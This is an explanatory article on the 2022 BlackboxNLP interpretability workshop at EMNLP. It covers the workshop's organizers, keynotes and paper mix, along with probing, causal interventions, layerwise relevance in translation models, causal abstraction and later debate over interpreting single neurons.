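# BlackboxNLP 2022: the interpretability workshop at EMNLP in Abu Dhabi

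## The workshop, its organizers and its programme

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on what happens inside neural networks that process human language. The name joins "black box", a device with visible inputs and outputs but hidden workings, to NLP, short for natural language processing, which includes translation, question answering and text generation. A neural network learns such a task from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, but reading those numbers doesn't reveal how the network gets from a sentence to an answer. Researchers at the workshop present methods for working this out and tests of how reliable those methods are.

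Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi ran the first edition in Brussels on 1 November 2018 (BlackboxNLP, 2018), alongside EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), one of the field's main conferences. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that more than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up. The workshop has returned every year since. The fifth edition took place on 8 December 2022, in Abu Dhabi and online, again with EMNLP. The organizers scheduled the ninth for 28 October 2026 in Budapest (BlackboxNLP, 2026).

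In 2018 the founders asked what representations and computations a network learns. The BlackboxNLP (2022) call for papers listed four questions: how to assess what models learn; how to define the properties an interpretable model should have and measure whether existing models have them; how to build more interpretable models; and what analysis tools can reveal about a system's inductive biases. These biases are the kinds of rule a system tends to learn when its training data fit several.

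The organizers were Jasmijn Bastings (Google Research), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Yanai Elazar and Sarah Wiegreffe (both Allen Institute for AI), Dieuwke Hupkes (Meta AI) and Naomi Saphra (New York University). Belinkov and Hupkes had helped to run the previous three editions, according to the BlackboxNLP (2022) website. Google sponsored the workshop, and its money helped some participants to attend. Three invited speakers gave keynotes: Lena Voita of Facebook AI Research on how translation systems change during training, Catherine Olsson of Anthropic on induction heads (small pattern-completing components inside language models), and David Bau of Northeastern University on editing a model's parameters directly.

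In the preface to the BlackboxNLP (2022) proceedings, the organizers reported 76 submissions and a programme of three keynotes, four oral presentations and 74 posters. The posters comprised 33 archival papers, 13 extended abstracts and 28 Findings papers. Archival papers presented finished, unpublished research in up to eight pages, and the workshop published them in its proceedings. Extended abstracts were two pages long and could cover work in progress or work already published elsewhere. EMNLP had already reviewed the Findings papers and accepted them for its Findings volume, so the workshop only provided a poster slot. The four talks were also archival papers, bringing the total in the proceedings to 37.

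The figure of 76 submissions may be wrong. The 2018 preface has nearly the same sentence with the same number, while the founders' later report gives 75 for that year. The two editions may have drawn equal numbers, or the 2022 organizers may have reused the old text without updating the figure. If 76 is right, the 50 accepted submissions (37 archival papers and 13 abstracts) were about two thirds of the total. The programme figures are more reliable because anyone can check them by counting the titles in the timetable. They also show that the growth since 2018 came from Findings papers, without which the 2022 edition would have had 46 posters, compared with 47 in 2018.

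### Basic concepts

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. If it has learned English subject-verb agreement, it gives *admire* a higher probability than *admires* after *the doctors*, and *admires* the higher probability after *the doctor*.

The model computes long lists of numbers between reading the words and producing the probabilities. Each list is a hidden state, also called a representation, and each number in it is a neuron or unit. Two designs were common in the workshop's papers. The older one, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads one word at a time and updates a running hidden state. The transformer, the design behind BERT and the GPT models, keeps a separate hidden state for every word and revises it in each layer. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. In *the doctors near the lawyer*,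 for instance, a head could copy the information that *doctors* is plural to the position of *lawyer*, where the model has to predict the verb.

The last step is simple arithmetic. Every word $v$ in the vocabulary has its own list of weights $w_v$, and its score is the dot product $h \cdot w_v$ with the final hidden state $h$: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The model therefore favours *admire* exactly when

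$$h \cdot (w_{\text{admire}} - w_{\text{admires}}) > 0.$$

A probe is a second, much smaller system that a researcher trains on the hidden states. In the example, the researcher would collect many hidden states from sentences with singular and plural subjects, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum $p \cdot h + b$ and classifies the subject as plural when the result is positive. If the probe is accurate on sentences outside its training set, the plural is decodable from the hidden state.

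In an intervention, a researcher replaces a value inside a model while it runs and checks whether the output changes. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, a paper in the 2022 proceedings, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used interventions to study number agreement in an LSTM. They searched for a small set of neurons whose replacement changes the probabilities of the singular and plural verb. Neuron 776 turned up in all 25 runs, and Lakretz and colleagues had already found it in 2019.

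Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. Someone might explain a model's choice of *admire* by pointing to the plural ending on *doctors*. If the model in fact favours *admire* after any noun, because that form was more common in its training text, the explanation is unfaithful even though it is correct about English grammar.

### Encoding information and using it

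A probe can find plural information in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information to choose its verb. To see this with the arithmetic above, imagine a final hidden state of only two numbers, which is $(1, 0.5)$ after a plural subject and $(-1, 0.5)$ after a singular one. A probe that looks at the first number is right every time. Now let $w_{\text{admire}} - w_{\text{admires}}$ be $(0, 2)$. The product is $0 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for the plural subject and also 1 for the singular, so the model picks *admire* in both cases. An intervention would reveal that the model doesn't use the first number, since flipping it from 1 to −1 doesn't change the output.

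Something similar happens in real models. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from many points in training. For the prompt *The keys to the cabinet*, an early snapshot of the one-billion-parameter model favoured the wrong verb, *is*. When the researchers scored the same hidden state with the finished model's word weights, *are* scored higher. Across their agreement tests, probes could read whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output favoured the right verb.

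A cleaner case comes from a small transformer that completes bracket sequences, a task in which the researcher knows what a correct solution needs. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could decode three quantities from the model: how deeply the brackets nest, a distance in the nesting structure, and which open bracket is due to close next. Removing the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance. Blocking the attention link to the bracket due to close made performance collapse. (Deleting a direction and cutting a link are different operations, so the comparison isn't quite like for like, but the near-zero effect of the first is informative by itself.)

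An earlier difficulty is that the probe itself may do the learning. Alishahi and colleagues described such a result from the first workshop, where Zhang and Bowman found that probes reach quite high accuracy on grammatical categories even with an untrained LSTM whose parameters are random. Such a network still passes along information about nearby words, and a probe can learn the categories from that. Researchers responded with control tasks, in which they give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) briefly explains that a probe that also does well on random labels may simply be memorizing words.

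Control tasks deal with memorization, but they don't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Testing that requires changing the model. Elazar, later one of the 2022 organizers, and colleagues had used a probe to find the direction that carries a property, removed that direction from the hidden states, and measured how much the model's performance changed. In the two-number example, this test would correctly show no change.

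The gap matters quite a lot in practice if the aim is to predict behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), researchers trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 transformers and compared the scores with each model's accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The probe scores did not clearly predict accuracy. Researchers can't settle the matter by inspecting the probe's weights either. For a probe that separates true from false statements, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which model features to remove. Removing features chosen by taking into account how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing those closest to the probe's direction.

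Probes are still useful because they can show a researcher where to intervene. The best paper of the 2018 workshop, by Giulianelli, Hupkes and colleagues, already used them this way. They decoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from a language model's hidden states. When the probe was wrong, they adjusted the hidden state in the direction that would correct the probe's answer, and the model's own predictions improved. The intervention therefore gave evidence that the model uses the information the probe decoded.

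### The mix of papers

Probing was the most visible method in the 2022 proceedings. Eight of the 37 archival titles contain "probe" or "probing", while two name interventions or causal mediation. Causal mediation measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen internal component. The call for papers also gave probing, but not interventions, its own line in an explicitly open-ended list of topics.

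The abstracts in the BlackboxNLP 2022 proceedings show that paper titles are only a rough guide to method. *Probing GPT-3's Linguistic Knowledge on Semantic Tasks* scores the model's answers to questions and uses no classifier on hidden states. *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models*, by Abdelali and colleagues, does probe hidden states, though its title doesn't mention probing.

The proceedings also leave out part of the causal work, so they somewhat understate its share of the 2022 programme. Atticus Geiger and colleagues presented *Faithful, Interpretable Model Explanations via Causal Abstraction*, on cases where a simple high-level algorithm correctly predicts what interventions do to a network. It was one of the 13 extended abstracts, which the workshop did not print, so only its title appears, in the timetable. *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Results in Neural Math Problem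 Solvers* is likewise listed there but not printed.

*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022), one of the archival papers, examined OpenAI's image generator DALLE-2 rather than a text-only model. The table shows where it fits among the main kinds of archival paper. Papers are sorted by how the researchers got their main evidence, based on the abstract and not the title. Some papers combine two approaches, so the categories are not sharply divided.

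| What the researchers did | Example from the proceedings |
|---|---|
| Read or compared hidden states | Yi and colleagues: probes for English verb classes in BERT and similar models |
| Changed values inside a model | De Cao and colleagues: neurons behind verb agreement in an LSTM |
| Varied the input and scored the output | Rassin and colleagues: words with two meanings in DALLE-2 |
| Tested explanations | Amini and Kosseim: a faithfulness score for attention weights |
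| Built or retrained a model | Hein and Diepold: a very small network that generalizes to new combinations of commands |

Rassin and colleagues started from a basic property of language, that each word in a sentence has one role. *A bat is flying over a baseball stadium* can be about an animal or a wooden stick, but no reader takes it to be about both. DALLE-2 drew both in 11 of 12 images. Over 17 prompts of this type, with 12 images each, both meanings appeared in 164 of 204 images, or about 80%. (The running text of the paper has 216 images, which doesn't fit its own counts per prompt.)

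They also found that properties leak from one object to another. *A fish and a gold ingot* produced a golden fish every time, while *a fish and an ingot* never did. Across six such pairs of prompts, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of images, against 15.2% for the controls. In ten further pairs, the leak came from a word that already named an object: *a zebra and a street* produced a pedestrian crossing, while *a zebra and a gravel street* did not. The rates were 92.5% and 6.6%. The word doesn't have to appear in the prompt. When the researchers asked for a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site, they got both the bird and the machine called a crane.

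The controls are strong evidence that the extra word, or the description, causes the effect. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand to bring out the flaw, so percentages such as 80% don't estimate how often an ordinary user would meet it. More explicit wording, such as *a fruit bat*, mostly removed the problem. The much smaller DALLE-mini did not show it at all, which the researchers suspected was due to lower capacity rather than better language processing. Because OpenAI had not released DALLE-2's code, they had only prompts and pictures to work with and could not determine whether the fault lay in the part that encodes the text or the part that draws the image.

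## Probes, training analysis and tests of explanations

The evidence in the four papers that the organizers picked for talks came from reading hidden states, comparing them across models, or scoring model output. None of the papers changed a value inside a running model. One added random noise to hidden states, but only after copying them out of the model, so the noise affected a probe, not the model. Lena Voita's keynote likewise followed translation models through their training without interfering with them.

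### Probing with noise

In that talk, Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, asked which part of a hidden state a probe gets its information from. A list of numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with a direction and a length (the norm). The arrow for $(3, 4)$ has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Earlier probing work had concentrated on the individual numbers. Klubička and Kelleher suspected that the length alone might carry some linguistic information, and tested this as follows:

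1. Turn each sentence into one vector by averaging the vectors of its words. They did this for BERT and for GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector based on which words tend to occur near it.
2. Train a probe (here a small neural network) to predict a property of the sentence, and score it on a test set.
3. Randomize the length but keep the direction, so that $(3, 4)$ might become $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2. Train and score a new probe.
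4. Randomize the direction but keep the length, so that $(3, 4)$ might become $(-4, 3)$. Train and score again.
5. Randomize both, which leaves nothing to learn from.
6. Repeat each condition 50 times, average the scores, and compute a 99% confidence interval. Where two intervals overlap, treat the conditions as equal.

Without retraining, a probe might fail on noisy vectors just because they differ from the intact ones it was trained on. Retraining lets it learn to use whatever information is left.

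The score is the AUC. For a yes-or-no property, this is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The sentence-length task has six length bands, and the score averages over them.)

| What the probe received | GloVe: sentence length | BERT: swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Intact vectors | .9475 | .9382 |
| Random length | .9384 | .9371 |
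| Random direction | .5481 | .5560 |
| Both random | .5001 | .4972 |

The last two rows show that the length of a GloVe vector carries some information about how long the sentence is. With only the direction randomized, the probe scored between .5468 and .5494, and with both direction and length randomized, it scored between .4990 and .5012. These intervals are far apart, and the two conditions differ only in whether the vector keeps its original length. The first two rows are less informative. The score drops by .0091 when the vector's length is removed, but Klubička and Kelleher advise against relying on this difference. Similar small drops appeared in tasks where the vector's length turned out to carry no information, so the noise itself probably causes them.

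A score of .5481 is only .048 above guessing, though, while the intact vectors score .448 above it. With the direction alone, the probe scores .9384, so nearly all the information the length provides is also available from the direction.

The signal may also come more from averaging than from GloVe. For example, the word vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have length 1, but their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, has length 0.71. Vectors tend to cancel out more as more of them are averaged, and longer sentences did have shorter GloVe vectors (a correlation of −0.38). Klubička and Kelleher cite a statistical explanation of this kind that Adi and colleagues gave in 2017.

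BERT's vector length carries a different sort of information. The clearest case is the task in the table's last column, where the probe has to detect whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. With only the length to go on, it scored .5560. It also scored .5272 at spotting sentences with an out-of-place noun or verb, and .5093 at identifying a sentence's top-level grammatical structure. Sentences with swapped words tended to have shorter vectors. Klubička and Kelleher suspect a link to BERT's attention layers, which use vector length to limit the contribution of uninformative words, but they didn't test this. (By their own overlap rule, sentence length should be on BERT's list too: .5047 against .4997, each give or take .0008. They leave it out.)

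GloVe scored .5017 on the swapped-word task even with intact vectors. This was almost inevitable, because its word vectors ignore context and their average doesn't depend on word order. The result is a useful check that the probe doesn't detect information where there is none.

The confidence intervals measure only how much the score varies with the random noise and the probe's starting weights, not how much it would vary with other sentences or other kinds of probe. With 50 runs, even very small differences become statistically significant. For example, the length of GloVe vectors counts as carrying information about which words a sentence contains because of a difference between .5040 and .4999.

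In a follow-up, *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) expected idioms to behave like swapped words, since *spill the beans* also puts words together in an unusual way. They trained probes on sentences with 21 expressions, used either idiomatically or literally, and tested them on seven others. The BERT probe scored .8411 with intact vectors but .4991, no better than guessing, with only the vectors' length. Further analysis gave conflicting results, partly because of problems with the dataset, and they left the question open.

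### Later use and criticism of probes

Klubička and Kelleher say they aim to find out whether information is present in a vector. Their experiments don't test whether BERT uses the length of its vectors, and later criticism has focused mainly on this gap between encoding information and using it. Digvijay Ingle, who also gave one of the 2022 talks, and co-authors later studied language models tuned for contact centres. They disputed that probes reveal what a model has fundamentally learned and that probe scores reflect how well it does its job. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* made a similar case for syntax in 2025, with a much broader set of models.

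Researchers still used probes in 2026, but in the bracket-sequence and Pythia studies described earlier they also checked the probe's findings against the model's behaviour. A natural next step for *Probing with Noise* would be a similar check, rescaling vectors inside BERT to see whether its predictions change. Without that, the method can show where information is available to a probe, which is still useful to anyone who works with the vectors directly. For example, cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, compares only their directions, so it ignores any information in their lengths.

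### Comparing hidden states

Two of the talks compared whole sets of hidden states. In *Investigating the Characteristics of a Transformer in a Few-Shot Setup*, Ingle, Tripathi and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when an existing model is trained further on only a handful of labelled examples. They compared the hidden states of RoBERTa, a model of the BERT type, before and after such training. The hidden states had barely changed in the early layers but had changed a lot in the later ones.

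This suggested leaving the early layers unchanged, so Ingle and colleagues froze the first half of the layers and trained only the second half. They tested this on six sentence classification tasks with 8 to 64 examples per class. Training took less time, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved by up to 8%. With two specialized few-shot methods, freezing saved time but left performance about the same. The comparison of hidden states was a good guide to which layers training could skip, but it doesn't show what those layers compute.

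Badr Abdullah and Dietrich Klakow studied acoustic word embeddings, which are vectors for recordings of spoken words. A good model places different recordings of the same word close together. Some cognitive scientists use these models to study how people process speech, so it matters what determines the arrangement of the vectors. According to the abstract in the BlackboxNLP proceedings, the training objective affected the arrangement more than the network's design did. If so, a resemblance between such a model and human listeners may be due in good part to the task researchers trained it on.

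### Lena Voita's keynote on how translation models learn

Before neural networks became standard, translation systems had separate parts for making the output fluent, translating individual words, and putting them in the right order. A neural system learns all of this in a single network. In her keynote abstract for BlackboxNLP, Voita proposed to examine this learning process in two ways, from inside the model and from its translations alone.

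*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measures how much the source sentence and the prefix each contribute when a translation system picks its next word. The prefix is the part of the translation the system has already written. The method, layerwise relevance propagation, gives the chosen word a relevance of 1 and passes this relevance back through the network, layer by layer, to the input words.

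Suppose unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the layer below adds to it (the value of unit $i$ times the weight between them). Leaving out a constant term, the share that unit $i$ receives is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \cdot \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}$$

where the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. If $R_j$ is 0.6 and three units contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 0.45, 0.15 and 0. The total is still 0.6. Because the rule preserves the total at every step, the relevance of the source words and that of the prefix add up to 1. For the first word of a translation the source gets all of it, since there is no prefix yet.

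Shares that add up to 1 aren't necessarily correct, because a rule that divided the relevance badly could also produce them. Voita and colleagues also ignored negative contributions because heatmaps that included them showed no reasonable patterns, so their expectations had some influence on the measure. Two results give better grounds for trusting the measure. When they gave the model the beginning of an unrelated sentence as its prefix, the source share fell sharply, even if the prefix was one word long. This is expected when a system hallucinates, writing fluent text unrelated to the source. The source share was also highest under a training method that Wang and Sennrich had separately found to reduce hallucinations.

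The outside view comes from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*. They saved copies of English–German and English–Russian systems at many points in training, had each copy translate the same sentences, and examined the results. They also repeated the relevance measurements, so the two views can be laid side by side. Training went through three stages:

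- **Fluency.** The source share falls. In the first 500 steps, the English–Russian system produced only the ten most frequent word pieces of Russian. Frequent pairs and phrases followed, mostly with no connection to the source sentence.
- **Word-by-word translation.** The source share rises and quality climbs quickly. After 20,000 steps, a quarter of the training run, quality was already good, but the translations mostly kept the word order of the source.
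- **Reordering.** The source share changes little. Between steps 40,000 and 80,000 the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose by only 0.4 points. Word order meanwhile kept moving away from that of the source.

The researchers measured word order partly with the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to turn one order into another, divided by the maximum possible. If a translation puts source words 1, 2, 3 in the order 2, 3, 1, the distance is two swaps out of a possible three, or 0.67. The change in the last stage of training is easy to miss with BLEU but visible in individual sentences. At the start of that stage, for example, the system left out part of *axis configuration*, which Russian can't express in the English order.

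The two views agree well on the first two stages. On the third, they agree mainly in that relevance and BLEU are both nearly flat, and only the word-order scores show that the system is still learning. The relevance scores could also be misread on their own. In *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, a write-up of a talk on this work, Voita describes an early hypothesis that the model learns simple patterns, such as word-by-word translation, when its relevance becomes concentrated on fewer words. That concentration happens in the first stage, but the translations from that stage turned out to consist of common phrases, and word-by-word translation came later.

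The same three stages appeared in an LSTM and in a transformer built like a language model, so they don't depend on one design. Voita and colleagues also used the finding to improve a fast translation system that produces all the words of a sentence at once. Such systems learn better from simple translations than from human ones, and engineers usually generate the simple translations with a fully trained teacher system. Taking them from the teacher at 40,000 training steps instead of 200,000 improved the fast system by 1.1 BLEU points, presumably because the earlier translations stay closer to the source order. This supports the claim about word order but doesn't identify which parts of the network do the reordering.

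### Are good explanations useful?

The remaining talk was about explanations that a model writes in plain language. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of producing them with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The single-task design learns only to write explanations, while the multi-task design learns to write an explanation and choose an answer at the same time. In both cases, a separate BERT classifier then reads the question and the explanation and gives its own answer. A useful explanation should improve the classifier's performance.

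They used two datasets that come with human-written explanations. In ECQA, the system answers common-sense questions with five options each. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Three of the researchers rated 200 examples from each dataset, judging among other things whether the explanation gave a valid reason for the answer and whether it added new information. The ECQA results were:

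| Explanation | Rated valid | Rated as adding information | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8% |
| Human-written | 49.0% | 17.3% | 94.5% |
| Single-task GPT-2 | 28.5% | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| Multi-task GPT-2 | 10.7% | 21.1% | 46.8% |

The raters found single-task explanations valid nearly three times as often as multi-task ones, yet the classifier did equally well with either kind. Kunz and colleagues think what the multi-task model makes up may help the classifier. For example, one question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake. For the option *painful memories*, the single-task model gave the sensible explanation that this is not a feeling. The multi-task model wrote about a person who fears being embarrassed, which is irrelevant to that option but might hint at a better answer. Kunz and colleagues didn't test this idea.

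The GPT-2 accuracies in the table come from classifiers trained on explanations from the same generator. Classifiers trained only on human explanations did much worse with generated ones, at 25.3% and 23.1%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. They had learned to rely on the explanation, which is reasonable when a person wrote it. Human explanations in these datasets often reveal the answer. Some in ECQA just state that an option is incorrect, and in e-SNLI a classifier can reach 96.8% accuracy from the explanation alone. The 94.5% in the table is therefore not a fair target for how much good reasoning could improve accuracy.

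The paper's title is somewhat broader than its evidence. On e-SNLI the two designs got similar ratings (67.0% and 68.8% valid) and similar accuracy (86.6% and 86.3%), so the evidence for a mismatch between ratings and usefulness comes from one comparison on ECQA. Generated explanations didn't help on e-SNLI, since the classifier reached 89.8% without them. The models were small even for 2022, and Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently.

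Neither measure shows whether an explanation is faithful. A rater judges whether the text makes sense, and the classifier's accuracy depends on whether the text contains helpful clues. GPT-2's explanations could score well on both measures even if an unrelated process produced its answers. Kunz and colleagues strongly advise against treating generated explanations as evidence of how a model reached its prediction.

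## Finding causes by changing a model's internal values

Several papers outside the four talks changed values inside running models, as did the work David Bau presented in his keynote. Much of that work builds on causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in 2001 and NLP researchers later adapted to neural networks. The method separates an input's indirect effect, which passes through a chosen component, from its direct effect, which bypasses that component.

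Suppose a model's score for *admire* minus its score for *admires* is −2 after *the doctor* and 2 after *the doctors*. The total effect of making the noun plural is 4. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, a researcher runs *the doctor* again but sets that neuron to the value it had for *the doctors*. If the difference rises from −2 to 1, the indirect effect is 3. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs *the doctors* with the neuron held at its value for *the doctor*. If the difference is now −1, it has risen by 1 from −2, so the direct effect is 1. Here the two effects add up to the total, but in a real network they often don't, because components interact.

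### Searching for a small set of neurons

Earlier studies of number agreement tested neurons one at a time, usually by setting each to zero. This misses effects that require several neurons together, and zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. Trying every combination is impractical, since 1,300 neurons contain about 120 billion sets of four. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* instead searches for sets of neurons using gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks.

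The search learns two lists, each as long as the hidden state $h$. The mask $m$ has a 1 for every neuron to replace and a 0 for the rest, and $b$ holds the replacement values. The altered state is

$$h' = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. If $h$ is $(0.2, -0.7, 0.5)$, $m$ is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the second value in $b$ is 0.9, then $h'$ is $(0.2, 0.9, 0.5)$. The search tries to make this ratio as small as possible:

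$$\frac{p(d \mid x, h')}{p(t \mid x, h')}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $d$ is the verb form the model originally preferred and $t$ is the other form. The ratio starts above 1 and falls below 1 when the intervention flips the model's preference. De Cao and colleagues limit the number of ones in the mask to 2% of the neurons, or 26. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions. Gradient descent doesn't work on a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, so the mask takes in-between values during the search, and the researchers round them afterwards.

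They applied this to an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, using synthetic sentences. In one version they replaced values only at the subject of the sentence, and in the other at every word before the prediction. In a second task, the model chose *he* or *she* after a phrase such as *The ranger yelled because*.

| Task and place of the intervention | Decisions flipped | Neurons used (average) |
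|---|---|---|
| Verb number, subject only | 91.5% | 5.7 |
| Verb number, every word | 95.8% | 2.0 |
| Pronoun gender, subject only | 93.9% | 5.3 |
| Pronoun gender, every word | 99.9% | 3.0 |

These figures are from the proceedings. The verb-number figures differ in the December 2021 preprint, where changing five neurons at the subject flipped 88.8% of decisions and changing about three at every word flipped 99.3%. In both versions, changing a tiny fraction of the 1,300 neurons reverses most decisions. The result also held for five newly trained LSTMs, where changing 4.7 neurons flipped 88.7% of decisions on average.

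The search finds different neurons depending on the kind of intervention. In the published results, neuron 776 appears in all ten runs that changed every word, but in only two of the ten that changed the subject alone. Neuron 79 appears in all 20. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the neurons they found at the subject start a memory of its grammatical number, which other parts of the LSTM then carry to the verb. This would explain why the hidden state soon returns almost to normal while the verb still changes.

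They also conclude that these neurons have no other discernible role, because the penalty on other predictions made little difference. It did make little difference in the subject-only version, but when they changed every word, it reduced the disturbance to other predictions by about a third (from 0.131 to 0.084 on their measure). The test sentences also used only 20 subject and object nouns and 15 verbs, so the experiment could miss other roles a neuron has in ordinary text.

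Changing 26 neurons chosen by an older method, integrated gradients, flipped only 31.5% of decisions. However, the researchers set those neurons to zero, while their own search could learn the most effective values. The gap between the two methods could therefore come from better values as much as from a better choice of neurons.

In another BlackboxNLP paper, Ban and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to study distributivity. *Ann and Bo smiled* is distributive because it implies that Ann smiled, whereas *Ann and Bo met* doesn't imply that Ann met. They found that how well models handle this distinction is associated with model size and vocabulary size.

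### The reappraisal of single neurons in 2026

By the mid-2020s, many researchers studying transformers had moved away from single neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break hidden states into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

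Several studies in 2026 challenged this by looking at neurons in the transformer's feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which process each position separately between the attention steps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with autoencoder features. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation still matters.

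Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model contributes *John* both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the unrelated topic of who wrote the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

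Even if individual neurons are readable, a model may need many of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

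That is far more than the two to six neurons in the LSTM, but the two numbers measure different things. De Cao and colleagues looked for the fewest neurons that can reverse one choice, while inneratom-ai counted how many a model needs to keep nearly all its predictions unchanged. A small set can still control a single behaviour in a large model. The 2026 work makes it more plausible that a researcher could work out what such neurons do, but the 90% estimate still needs an independent test.

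### Causal abstraction

A learned replacement value may be one the network never produces itself. In the LSTM experiments, most of the learned values were close to −1 or 1, the limits of an LSTM neuron's range. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by inserting a value that the same network computed for another input. Atticus Geiger and colleagues use these swaps to test whether a network works like a simple algorithm. Their extended abstract at the workshop, *Faithful, Interpretable Model Explanations via Causal Abstraction*, covered this approach, which the group also explained in a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab.

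The example in the post is a network that adds three numbers perfectly, using three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then combines the two results. If L3 holds the partial sum, the researcher can test the idea like this:

1. Run the hypothetical algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. The partial sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6] and record the partial sum, 9.
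3. Return to [1, 3, 5] and replace the partial sum 4 with 9. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by recording L3 on [4, 5, 6] and inserting it during the run on [1, 3, 5]. The hypothesis predicts 14.

If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, L3 has the same causal role as the partial sum. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if all its variables have counterparts like this. Causal mediation analysis is a special case in which the algorithm has just one variable between input and output.

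Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Suppose the network really copies each input into its own neuron (the first into L3, the second into L2, the third into L1) and adds all three at the end. Swapping L3 then replaces only the first number:

| Original input | L3 comes from | Algorithm predicts | Network gives |
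|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 9 + 5 = 14 | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| [1, 3, 5] | [2, 3, 7] | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| [4, 5, 6] | [1, 3, 5] | 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| [2, 2, 1] | [6, 1, 0] | 7 + 1 = 8 | 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 |

Only one swap in four matches, because the two inputs in that swap have the same second number. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 25%, although the network adds correctly every time. Geiger and colleagues had shown in 2022 that trained models can also have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect interchange accuracy.

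Geiger, Richardson and Potts published an early version of the method at BlackboxNLP in 2020 and used it to study how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain negation. The group worked out the theory in 2021. In 2022 they added interchange intervention training, which uses the swaps as extra training examples so that a network learns to follow a chosen algorithm. They published a general theory in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

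Locating a variable is difficult in practice because it could correspond to any part of a hidden state or any group of neurons. The group first used probes and similar tools to narrow down the candidates. Geiger and colleagues later developed distributed alignment search, which learns a new way of describing the hidden state, called an alignment map, and swaps values in that description.

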